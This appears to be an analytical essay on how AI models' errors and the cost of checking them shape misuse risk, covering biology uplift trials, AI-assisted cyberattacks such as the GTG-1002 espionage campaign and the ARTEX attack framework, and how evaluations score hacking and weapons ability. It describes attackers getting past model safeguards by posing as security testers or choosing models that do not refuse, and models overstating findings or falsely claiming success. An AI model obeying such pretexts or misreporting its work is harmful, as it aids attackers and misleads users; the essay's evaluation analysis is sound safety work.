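Written tests are graded against an answer key, so participants never have to run an experiment to check their answers, interpret an ambiguous result or decide whether to try again. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

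When answers take a lot of work to check, an unreliable model is less useful, but a given improvement in accuracy can be more valuable. Suppose an attacker had to test each answer with a two-week experiment that always gave a clear result. At 5% accuracy, finding a right answer would take 20 experiments on average, or 40 weeks. At 17%, it would take about six experiments, or 12 weeks. If each test took a minute, the same improvement would save only about 14 minutes.

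This calculation assumes that a wrong answer is the only reason an experiment can fail. If a novice also spoils half the experiments through carelessness, both durations double, and some right answers look wrong, so the novice may abandon good advice. A written test can't measure how often this happens, because nobody carries out the advice.

### Did errors block novices, or did the trial miss the effect?

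One interpretation of the Active Site trial is that wrong advice blocked novices who could not recognize it. The other is that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit, and that newer models would provide a larger benefit.

The trial's low statistical power is good reason to doubt that it ruled out a useful effect. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Only nine people completed them in total, so one or two lucky participants could have swung the result, as Active Site acknowledges. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if models had doubled the odds of completion, and about a 75% chance if they had tripled them.

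The pooled estimate's upper limit of 2.62 makes a very large benefit less likely. METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. But it warns that such trials may underestimate what models can do in practice, because participants may be slow to learn to use them and better tools may appear months after a model's release.

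The two readings are compatible. If wrong advice was an important obstacle in 2025, models that give better advice should remove part of it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts. They also found that these models answer badly written questions much better, which matters for novices because they often don't know what information to include. If lack of manual skill had been the only obstacle, better advice would have made much less difference.

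But correct advice on one step does not prove that a novice could complete the whole workflow. Active Site intends to repeat its trial, but most of the evidence on newer models comes from tests that involve no novices. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older question benchmark LAB-Bench, gave five AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked each to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratories' own decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so a user who knows what to ask may get much more from them than a novice would.

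Models may also start to help with the checks. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test that required GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow and design a two-stage assessment to validate its initial findings. Aum Shinrikyo lacked this kind of planning. But a simulation leaves out contaminated samples, careless handling and weeks of waiting for a result. Physical work still seems to hold back legitimate scientists as well. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

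Even a large uplift in a future trial would not mean an equally large increase in risk, because completing laboratory tasks is only part of what an attacker would have to do. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

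### Would experts benefit more?

Trials with novices may miss the people for whom unreliable models are most useful. Someone with training can ask more precise questions, recognize a wrong answer and fix it before spending weeks on an experiment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even basic university training in biology may make a difference.

A hypothetical example shows how much more an expert could gain from an unreliable model than a novice. Suppose a project requires five pieces of advice, all of which must be right, and a model is right 60% of the time. A novice who accepts everything has about an 8% chance of getting all five right. An expert who never rejects good advice, catches 80% of the bad advice and asks again each time has about a 53% chance. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the novice's chance becomes 77% and the expert's 95%. Experts can therefore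 benefit from a model while it is still too unreliable for novices, but their advantage shrinks as its error rate falls. If real projects follow this pattern, a trial that uses only novices' success as evidence of danger will detect the danger late.

There is little direct laboratory evidence for this. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience did not clearly change how much the models helped with cell culture, but all the participants were close to beginners. Experts may also gain less from a model because they can already do more without one. And there are far more novices than experts, so a small chance of success for each novice could add up to a larger total risk. A trained biologist led Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program, which suggests that evaluators should not study only novices, but the training did not prevent years of failure.

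Trials with experts are also harder to run. METR notes that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. Developers have instead tested biologists on written plans, with graders counting the critical failures. These tests again leave out the work of finding those failures in a laboratory.

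## What AI errors have cost attackers in recorded cases

Hackers have used AI in real attacks, and investigators have published accounts of what went wrong. Errors slowed some of these attackers and made others easier to spot. But the accounts don't measure how long the attackers spent finding errors, and they mostly cover attacks that somebody noticed.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude to do most of the work. The company calls the hackers GTG-1002 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. They targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful of them.

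The hackers persuaded Claude that the work was a legitimate security test. They built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In its public summary, Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

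The hackers had to check Claude's overstated findings, which included passwords that did not work and public information presented as an important discovery.

The false passwords were probably much easier to catch than the supposed secrets that were already public, because Claude was already testing passwords without human help. A login attempt can't show that information is public, so someone has to search for it or already know the subject. Claude also ranked the stolen data by its value as intelligence, and people reviewed the results only at the end, so an overrated document could go unquestioned until then.

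Anthropic's account does not show how many intrusions these errors prevented. If a handful means about five, the hackers broke into about one target in six. The other targets may have escaped because Claude failed, because their defenses held, or because Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts during its ten-day investigation. The hackers may also have had successes that Anthropic could not confirm.

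### How much work was left for people

Anthropic gives times for two parts of the operation. The last column below is calculated from them.

| | Claude's time | Human time | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8% to 14% |
| Extracting and analyzing a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4% to 14% |

The lowest shares come from pairing the shortest review with the longest run by Claude, and the highest come from pairing the longest review with the shortest run. If longer runs needed longer reviews, people did about 3% to 5% of the work in both examples.

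That is less than Anthropic's overall estimate of 10% to 20%, partly because the minutes in the examples cover only review and approval. People also had to choose targets and set up the attack software. Anthropic doesn't measure the time they lost to false results. If a person also spent an hour checking Claude's claims for each database operation, the human share would be 15% to 40%.

People probably could not have carefully validated hours of Claude's work in a few minutes, so either the software did most of the validation automatically or people did it where Anthropic could not see them.

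This second possibility is one reason to doubt the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic sees only what happens in Claude. It inferred how independently Claude was working from the speed and number of requests, and from how much more data Claude read than it wrote. The speed shows that nobody typed each request by hand, but people could have been checking results, using other models or redoing failed work on their own computers at the same time. The hackers also appear to have passed their access to other teams for longer operations. If those teams found that some of that access didn't work, Anthropic would not know.

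Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic published no technical records of the attack with it. Anthropic also corrected its public summary, which at first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says that Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

Even if the figure is right, it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much the hackers' skill mattered. Approving an attack takes minutes, but a person who approves the wrong one can expose the whole operation.

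### Attackers are automating their checks

If attackers can also automate the checking, a model's errors will take up less of their time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) includes several signs that they are trying to do this.

APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and validate exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Other groups combined AI agents with deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their attacks more reliable before using them. A group with suspected links to China used a tool that finds and confirms vulnerabilities to attack a Japanese technology company and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. Google also examined Android malware that uses a language model to choose its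 next action on the victim's phone. Its developers had added rules meant to stop the model from making things up.

Attackers are also making attempts cheaper. Some automatically create accounts to use free trials, and others share accounts to split the bill. Cheaper attempts and automatic checks both lower the cost per confirmed success.

Google does not report how often the automatic checks were right, or how many of the exploits worked on a real target.

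Attackers don't need to catch errors in parts of the output that the attack doesn't use. Google found an exploit that it is highly confident criminals developed with AI. It could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, provided the attacker already had a valid password. The code's explanatory notes included a severity score that the model had invented, but the exploit didn't depend on it. Google treats the invented score as one of the signs that a model wrote the code. The criminals had planned to use the exploit on many targets at once. Google may have stopped them by finding it first, so it is unknown how well the exploit would have worked.

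### Has AI made attacks sloppier?

Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, argued in a talk in Dublin in November 2026 that AI has made many attacks less effective (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*). She said her team frequently finds malware that doesn't work, or that does something completely different from what the comments in its code describe.

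Larson also described TA4903, a group that specializes in phishing and fraudulent business emails. Its emails used to be sophisticated, but since the group adopted AI, the text often hasn't matched the subject line or the attachment, and some messages have had no text at all. Its fake websites now tend to look alike, which makes them easier to recognize. Larson calls the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better hackers "marketing nonsense", though she accepts that it lets them work faster and on a larger scale.

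Her examples are good evidence that some individual attacks have become worse. They don't show that the attackers are worse off. Suppose AI halves the share of people who fall for an email, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, but lets the group send five times as many emails for the same money. The group would then have two and a half times as many victims. Coker's article has no figures for victims or income, so it can't settle whether TA4903 gained or lost. (Herley's argument that an implausible email can save a scammer time doesn't help with a blank one, which persuades nobody.)

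### BlueMoon, a flawed tool that spread

Larson's other main example is BlueMoon, an exploit kit (a ready-made package for attacking people through their browsers when they open a malicious web page). In Coker's account of the talk, hackers used language models to write the exploits, which often did not behave as intended and were easy for defenders to notice.

Proofpoint, which published its own analysis of the kit in *Once in a BlueMoon*, is less certain that AI was involved. It found no conclusive proof, but the signs include extensive logging, detailed comments about earlier failures and how to fix them, and a mention of a handover document, which AI agents often use to pass work between sessions. One message asks whoever is testing the kit to send back the full log, so somebody seems to have been running the kit and reporting the results for further revision. If a model did write the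 kit, this testing was part of the effort of checking the model's work.

It is also unclear whether a model caused the main weaknesses of the BlueMoon kit. The kit combined two flaws in Chrome with one in Windows, although Coker describes all three as Chrome flaws. The Windows part worked only on older versions, which Proofpoint says substantially reduced the number of possible targets and the chance of success. But that part appears to date from 2025, so the developer had probably reused an existing tool. The kit was also easy to notice because its default settings made it behave suspiciously after breaking in, but a person in a hurry could have chosen the same settings.

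The developer had a reason to hurry. Chrome is built on the open-source Chromium code, where a fix for one of the flaws appeared on August 7, 2026, but the fix did not reach ordinary Chrome users until September 3. For almost four weeks, anyone who could work out the flaw from the fix could attack browsers that were fully up to date. Proofpoint first saw BlueMoon in use on August 28, six days before Chrome's update. Taking another week to make the kit quieter would have used up the remaining time. When so little time is left, releasing a tool with known faults can be sensible.

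Three more espionage groups soon used the kit. Paganini (2026), in *Four Nation-State Actors Used the Same Chrome Zero-Day Exploit Kit*, says all four adopted it within 12 days, but the first attacks in Proofpoint's report all fall between August 28 and September 3. Some versions no longer had the revealing comments, one had disguised code, and one group had changed what the kit did after breaking in. A competent user can therefore correct some of the faults in a tool that someone else made carelessly.

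Proofpoint does not report how many victims there were. Four groups adopted the kit, which shows they expected it to be useful, but it might still have failed most of the time. BlueMoon is better evidence that attackers will use a flawed tool than that AI weakened their attacks.

### Faster, cheaper and noisier

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, summarizes the agency's November 24 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers are taking software that security testers built to run AI agents and using it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

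The agents exploit no new weaknesses and do nothing that a typical attacker could not already do. But they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from their failures at once and cost little to run. They are also noisy, producing a lot of activity that defenders can detect, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be quieter.

Neither Larson nor the NCSC sees AI creating new kinds of attack. They differ mainly in how they interpret the failures. Larson treats them as a sign of poor work, whereas the NCSC describes agents that can learn from a failure and try again almost immediately.

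The most widely discussed of these tools is ARTEX, which a developer released for free in July 2026. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) traces its use in attacks back to at least August. ARTEX needs a separate language model to make its decisions. It works with leading American models, but investigators who analyzed servers under attackers' control found that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and low price, and to their lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as security testing. Many attackers therefore seem willing to use a less capable model if it is cheap and doesn't refuse.

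ARTEX's activity may set off alarms, but it leaves defenders little time to react. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Staff who needed four hours to respond to an alarm would be too late to prevent that access, even if the alarm went off in the first minute.

The FBI describes activity in which security software blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach the computers that control access to a network. The FBI does not say whether the model made a mistake or whether the software would have stopped any model.

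*ARTEX Intrusions*, by the security company Huntress, reports that the ARTEX tool ran more than 270 commands in one hour, about one every 13 seconds. The tool also leaked some of its internal identifiers, which gave defenders something to search for, although the fault may lie with ARTEX and not with the language model it was using. Defenders can also provoke mistakes. In a staged test described in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) got the tool to waste part of its budget attacking itself.

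In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) listed "rapid modifications of failed requests" among the common signs of AI-driven attacks. A failure can therefore reveal that the attacker is an AI agent, but may delay it by only a few seconds.

Attackers used ARTEX against financial institutions in South Korea and stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. The success of another ARTEX attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, is harder to judge. According to the FBI's original alert, it "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts further down the supply chain. According to the text that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) printed six days later, it led to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. If most of the sign-ins failed, the attack was much less successful than the original wording implies.

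### When attackers can absorb the errors

The cases suggest that errors reduce an attacker's chance of success against each target and increase the risk of detection. How much protection this provides depends on whether the attacker needs to break into a particular organization.

Suppose an attacker tries 30 targets and has a one-in-six chance of breaking into each, roughly as in the GTG-1002 campaign. If the attempts are independent, the attacker breaks into five on average and has a 99.6% chance of breaking into at least one. If more errors halved the chance per target to one in 12, the average would fall to 2.5, but the chance of at least one success would still be about 93%. For an attacker who wanted one particular organization, the chance of success would fall from 17% to 8%.

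A thief who will take money or data from anyone can therefore tolerate many errors. An intelligence agency that fails to breach a foreign ministry usually can't make up for it by breaching a random company. GTG-1002's operators chose their targets, so succeeding against only a handful of the 30 may have disappointed them, or that handful may have included the targets they wanted most.

Attempts are not always independent, though. Anthropic says the campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and it then banned the hackers' accounts. Every additional target and retry gave Anthropic more to notice, and the bans affected all the intrusions at once. Attackers who run an open model on their own computers don't face this risk, because no developer is watching. A victim can still notice them, but that usually ends only one intrusion.

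### What investigators do not see

Incident reports are a biased sample because they cover only attacks that someone noticed. Errors make an attack easier to notice, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

Investigators often need a further clue, such as strange comments in the code or an invented severity score, to identify AI's role. Carefully edited code may look like human work. Suppose there are 200 attacks with AI, 100 careless and 100 careful. Victims notice 80 of the careless attacks and 20 of the careful ones. Investigators then recognize AI's role in 60 of the careless attacks and 5 of the careful ones. About 92% of the known AI attacks (60 of 65) would be careless, although the true share is half. Larson may therefore describe the attacks she sees accurately and still be wrong about AI-assisted attacks in general.

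The count of ARTEX users has a similar problem because it leaves out anyone who hid their control panel. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 panels exposed on the public internet, but the FBI thinks the true number is probably much higher.

Many failures also go unrecorded. If an exploit fails on the attacker's own machine, or an agent searches a company's website and finds no way in, there may be no incident to report. Published cases therefore leave out some of the most successful attacks and many of the least successful ones, so they can't show how often attacks succeed.

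Reports also arrive late. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that attacks had been rising since September.

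Records from the attackers' own tools would be less biased, because they include failed attempts as well as successes that no victim noticed. Anthropic had many such records for GTG-1002, but it only described Claude's errors and didn't publish how many there were or what share of Claude's claims were false. The ARTEX servers that investigators have analyzed might contain similar records. So far investigators have learned from them which models the attackers preferred, but the FBI hasn't reported in its alerts how often those models were wrong.

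## How evaluations should count errors and human checking effort

Investigators rarely publish how often an attacker's model was wrong or how long the attacker took to find out, so those figures have to come from controlled tests. Current tests usually count a model's failures but seldom measure how much work it would take a person to find them.

### Average scores and best attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company offers to vetted users, includes several ways of scoring hacking ability. In one test, the model tried five times to exploit each of 50 types of crash in Firefox, with some of the browser's defenses removed. It wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98%. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it wrote full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%.

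Like other benchmark averages, the 54% doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by retrying. Half of the runs included an automatic prompt to keep trying whenever the model stopped early. The prompt raised the average from 11.8 to 12.6 of 16 milestones, so some of the failures happened because the model stopped too soon, which an attacker can easily fix.

Partial credit can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In another test, models look for flaws in open-source software and earn a fifth of full marks for causing a certain type of crash. Mythos 5.1 earned some credit in 78.7% of trials, but it reached the top score, which requires taking control of the program, on only 17 of about 830 targets.

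Other grading rules make a model look less dangerous than it is. ExploitGym counts an exploit only if it uses the flaw that the evaluators supplied, although an exploit that uses a different flaw would be just as useful to an attacker. The model under test also judges which flaw its exploit used, so its errors can affect the grading.

Refusals cause a similar problem. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some biology tests but did very well on the ones they answered. Suppose a model refuses 60% of questions and gets half of the others right. It scores 20% if refusals count as errors and 50% if they don't. The higher figure is closer to the accuracy an attacker would get after bypassing refusals, although the refused questions may be harder than the rest.

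Some scores use the best of several outputs. In an RNA design exercise, Anthropic gave each model eight attempts and scored each attempt by the best sequence it proposed. The company now also reports the median sequence, which it finds distinguishes recent models better. The best sequence matters to someone who can test every design, but someone who can run only one test will usually get something closer to the median, unless the model can identify its best design.

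None of these scores measures how often a model claims success after failing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than its predecessors, but reports this in its assessment of the model's general behavior, separately from the hacking and weapons results. An evaluator would need both sets of results to estimate an attacker's effort.

### Expert ratings and counts of critical failures

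Nobody can safely carry out a plan for a biological or chemical weapon to see whether it works, so developers ask experts to judge plans that people write with a model's help. As of July 2025, only one of the seven developers covered by Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) had reported such a controlled trial. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

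In later virology trials, graders counted critical failures, or mistakes serious enough to ruin the work. *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports averages of 5.6 with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, so the counts may depend a good deal on who took part.

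A count of critical failures is closer than a percentage score to what an attacker needs to know, since one such failure may be enough to ruin a plan. But the risk implied by the count depends on how many of the failures someone can find and fix. Suppose failures occur independently, so that the share of plans with none is e^(−m), where *m* is the average number per plan. A fall from 6.6 to 4.3 would then raise that share tenfold, from 0.14% to 1.4%, but almost every plan would still contain at least one critical failure. If a reviewer could remove 80% of the failures, the shares would be 27% and 42%. So the same counts could describe a hopeless novice project or a serious threat from a group with a good reviewer.

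Experts rated Mythos 5.1 on two scales, uplift and feasibility. Uplift runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). Feasibility runs from 0 (fundamental errors in several steps) to 3 (a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes). The biologists' median uplift score was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0.

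Keeping the scales separate is useful because a model can save someone time on a plan that would still fail. But the feasibility score depends on the user as well as the model. Experts rated most of the scenarios they had developed with Mythos 5.1 as feasible. When some of Anthropic's science fellows tried to design something new with it, reviewers found their plans only marginally feasible. The model made errors of scale of tenfold or more and presented guesses as established figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. The ratings don't account for the time experts spent catching errors.

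Errors also affected Anthropic's decision about the model's risk level. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but not as able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, partly because the model makes mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. This reasoning is partly right, because the model has not removed the need for a scarce expert if only that expert can check its work. But it may have reduced how much of the expert's time is needed, perhaps from a year to an afternoon, and we cannot tell from the ratings by how much. Anthropic had called the same decision about its June model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

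In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes newer results from Anthropic's November system card. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 15 days are therefore the time saved on a plan that probably wouldn't work, and the time saved on a workable plan could be very different. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the higher threshold in biology but asks what score would have crossed it.

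### What the methods papers ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard, developed with 23 experts, for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. It asks developers to state which results would show that a model has a dangerous ability and which would rule it out. Developers should also report typical and best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty and a human comparison. If a model does the grading, they should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human graders or other automatic graders.

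A model card that met the STREAM standard would avoid many of the ambiguities in today's averages. But STREAM covers how well developers report a benchmark, not how good the benchmark is. Its checklist also leaves out false success reports and the time people spend checking. That is understandable for a benchmark, which has no user, but a developer could meet the whole standard without reporting either.

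*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for experiments with human participants. Its review of existing standards found little guidance on recording how much autonomy the AI had or how people accepted and changed its outputs. Evaluators would need these records to estimate checking effort. The paper also warns against outcome measures such as speed, which can improve without people getting better at the task. For example, participants in a misuse study who accepted every wrong answer would finish quickly.

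The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Suppose a model raises the share of people who complete a task from 20% to 40%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this needs about 80 people per group at the usual level and about 140 at the stricter one. The stricter level makes false alarms less likely, but overlooking a real danger may be the worse mistake in a misuse evaluation. An evaluator who can't recruit 280 people should not take a failure to reach 0.005 as evidence of safety. The guidelines also call for estimates of the effect's size with confidence intervals, which are more useful here than a yes-or-no result.

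### Help with writing a plan and help with fixing one

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tried to turn the vague idea of "material uplift" into a fixed rule. They tested an unreleased model by collecting plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 participants with little relevant training. Experts scored each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

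The study measures how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch (generative uplift) and improve a plan they already have (revisionist uplift). One group planned with the model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second.

This distinction matters for errors because a model that revises a plan is partly checking a person's work. A model could write poor plans but be good at spotting mistakes in other people's, or the reverse. In at least one of the four areas, the two effects went in opposite directions. However, no group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the revisionist uplift may come from the extra time.

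An improvement counts as material only if it appears on the same measure in both comparisons, is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the measure's scale. These requirements make a false alarm less likely. But a model that helps a great deal with writing plans and doesn't help with revising them could pass as safe, even though an attacker may need help with only one of these tasks.

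Gupta and colleagues count errors mainly by adding a reliability test. Experts estimate the chance that a plan would lead to a successful attack, and their average estimate must exceed a threshold based on how often known attempts have succeeded. Only the radiological plans met both this test and the rule for material uplift. Experts gave those plans an average chance of at least 21% of causing mass casualties, compared with as low as 2.6% for the biological plans. The developer then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds when the test was repeated.

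A plan full of mistakes gets a low probability, so errors reduce the score. But the experts judged each plan as written, while someone carrying it out would discover some mistakes, might fix them, and would probably make new ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are projections, since nobody is allowed to test such plans.

### Should errors lower the estimated risk?

One argument for counting errors is that people can't always make use of what a model can produce. A benchmark gives credit for a right answer even if the user would have rejected it or preferred a wrong one. In the biology trials, novices often scored lower than the models they were using. Two models with the same success rate can also create very different amounts of work for their users if only one reports its failures.

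Overestimating risk also does harm. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, block some harmless security work because the company wanted a wide safety margin. If it based that margin on abilities that no attacker could use in practice, defenders would lose access with no gain in safety.

Opponents of discounting risk for errors reply that how users perform in a trial is a poor guide to what users will be able to do next year. Attackers can retry, compare several models and learn which answers to distrust. Wei and colleagues' $36 improvements to a weak hacking agent show how much a single-attempt score can understate what an attacker could do.

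However, all of these methods require a way to recognize a right answer, and several models may agree on the same mistake. Evaluators can reasonably ignore most errors when an attacker can check an exploit in seconds, but not when a check takes two weeks and expertise. They can find out which situation applies by giving participants the checks that an attacker would have.

Another argument against discounting for errors is that evaluations already miss some of what models can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the people in Anthropic's RNA exercise had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. It also notes that the evaluations behind the company's decision may have involved fewer than ten experts. On this view, a discount would lower an estimate that is already too low.

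But nobody knows whether the two mistakes are the same size, so leaving one in place is a bad way to correct the other. Evaluators can check for missed ability directly by giving the model more compute and seeing whether its score rises. Some automated tests may also overstate ability. Anthropic says it designs its tests to bring out particular abilities as fully as possible, and that even experienced scientists struggle to get the most out of a model in real research.

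A cautious test should perhaps err toward overestimating uplift. Overlooking a dangerous model could be much worse than restricting a safe one, especially if the developer is about to publish the model's weights. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

This is a good reason to include a generous test, but not to rely on it alone. Gupta and colleagues also asked experts whether the model's instructions were as good as those of a teacher with a PhD. The model passed in all four areas, including biology, where they found no material uplift. A test that nearly every new model passes can't help anyone decide which models need more protection.

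Evaluators could avoid much of this dispute by publishing two estimates. The higher one would assume that the attacker can recognize every success without effort. The lower one would be what representative users achieved, given the errors they missed and the time they spent checking. If both estimates fall on the same side of a threshold, the errors don't affect the decision. If the threshold lies between them, a developer who calls the model safe is relying on errors, and should say which errors and who could catch them.

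### A study that would measure both

To produce the two estimates, evaluators could extend the comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues propose between people, a model and the two together. The study would have five groups:

- people with their usual tools
- people with their usual tools and an automatic check
- people with the model
- people with the model and an automatic check
- the model working alone

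Evaluators need a group that gets the automatic check but no model. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the check makes the model more useful or just helps everyone. The tasks, such as repairing faults in unfamiliar software, should be harmless but require skills similar to those needed for misuse. Evaluators must know the right result and hide it from participants. Participants without the automatic check should decide for themselves when they have succeeded, because staff who tell them would be doing part of the work the study is meant to measure.

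For each task, evaluators would record:

- **Success:** whether the final result works
- **False success reports:** how often the model, and then the participant, claims a success that isn't real
- **Errors noticed:** the share of the model's errors that the participant catches before acting on them
- **Checking time:** the minutes a person spends finding out whether outputs work
- **Spending:** the cost of the model, materials and any outside help

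The number of errors participants notice is the hardest to measure, because someone has to know how many errors there were. Instead of searching transcripts for errors, as in the Active Site trial, evaluators could insert known errors into some of the model's outputs and count how many participants catch. The inserted errors would have to resemble the model's own, or the result would only show how well people spot artificial ones. People often check an answer while they read it, so evaluators should also decide beforehand what counts as checking time.

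With 140 people in each of the four human groups, the study would need 560 participants, slightly more than Gupta and colleagues had. Giving each person several short tasks would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because the same person's results tend to be similar across tasks.

### Two models with the same success rate

Suppose the study compares two hypothetical models, A and B. With either model, each attempt takes ten minutes to set up and succeeds 40% of the time. Both models report all their successes, but Model A also reports 10% of its failures as successes, and Model B reports 80% of them. Checking a reported success takes a person an hour. Someone without a model needs three hours to do the task and one to check the result.

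| Per confirmed success | No model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Work other than checking | 180 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| Checking by hand | 60 min | 69 min | 132 min |
| Total human time | 240 min | 94 min | 157 min |
| Uplift (times faster) | | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Total with a one-minute automatic check | 181 min | 26 min | 27 min |
| Uplift with that check | | 6.9 | 6.7 |

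A test of the models working alone would rate them as equally dangerous. But people work 2.6 times as fast with Model A and only 1.5 times as fast with Model B, because users of Model B spend more than an hour extra on false reports for each real success. If an attempt costs $2 and a person's time is worth $30 an hour, each real success takes $5 of attempts with either model, plus $47 of human time with Model A or about $79 with Model B.

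The automatic check removes nearly all of the difference between the models and raises the uplift from both. If a developer called Model B safer because of its false reports, that claim would no longer hold once somebody built such a check, so the study needs groups with and without the check.

### Why evaluators must measure trust

These figures assume that people check every reported success. If they accepted the first reported success without checking it, they would finish much sooner, but they would have a working result only about 87% of the time with Model A and 45% with Model B. The uplift measured in a study will therefore depend on how much its participants trust the model, which evaluators may not be able to predict from the error rate.

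Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, give reason to doubt that they can. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. Each participant was randomly assigned to see one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and won 50 cents each time it drew the right diagram.

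| Errors seen | Average bid | Expected winnings at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column, calculated from the prize, shows what someone would bid if they expected the same success rate and cared only about average winnings. People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only six cents where expected winnings fell by 20 cents. They were wary of a tool that was right nine times out of ten, and only slightly more wary of one that was right half the time. This may have been rational, since participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they could do that well.

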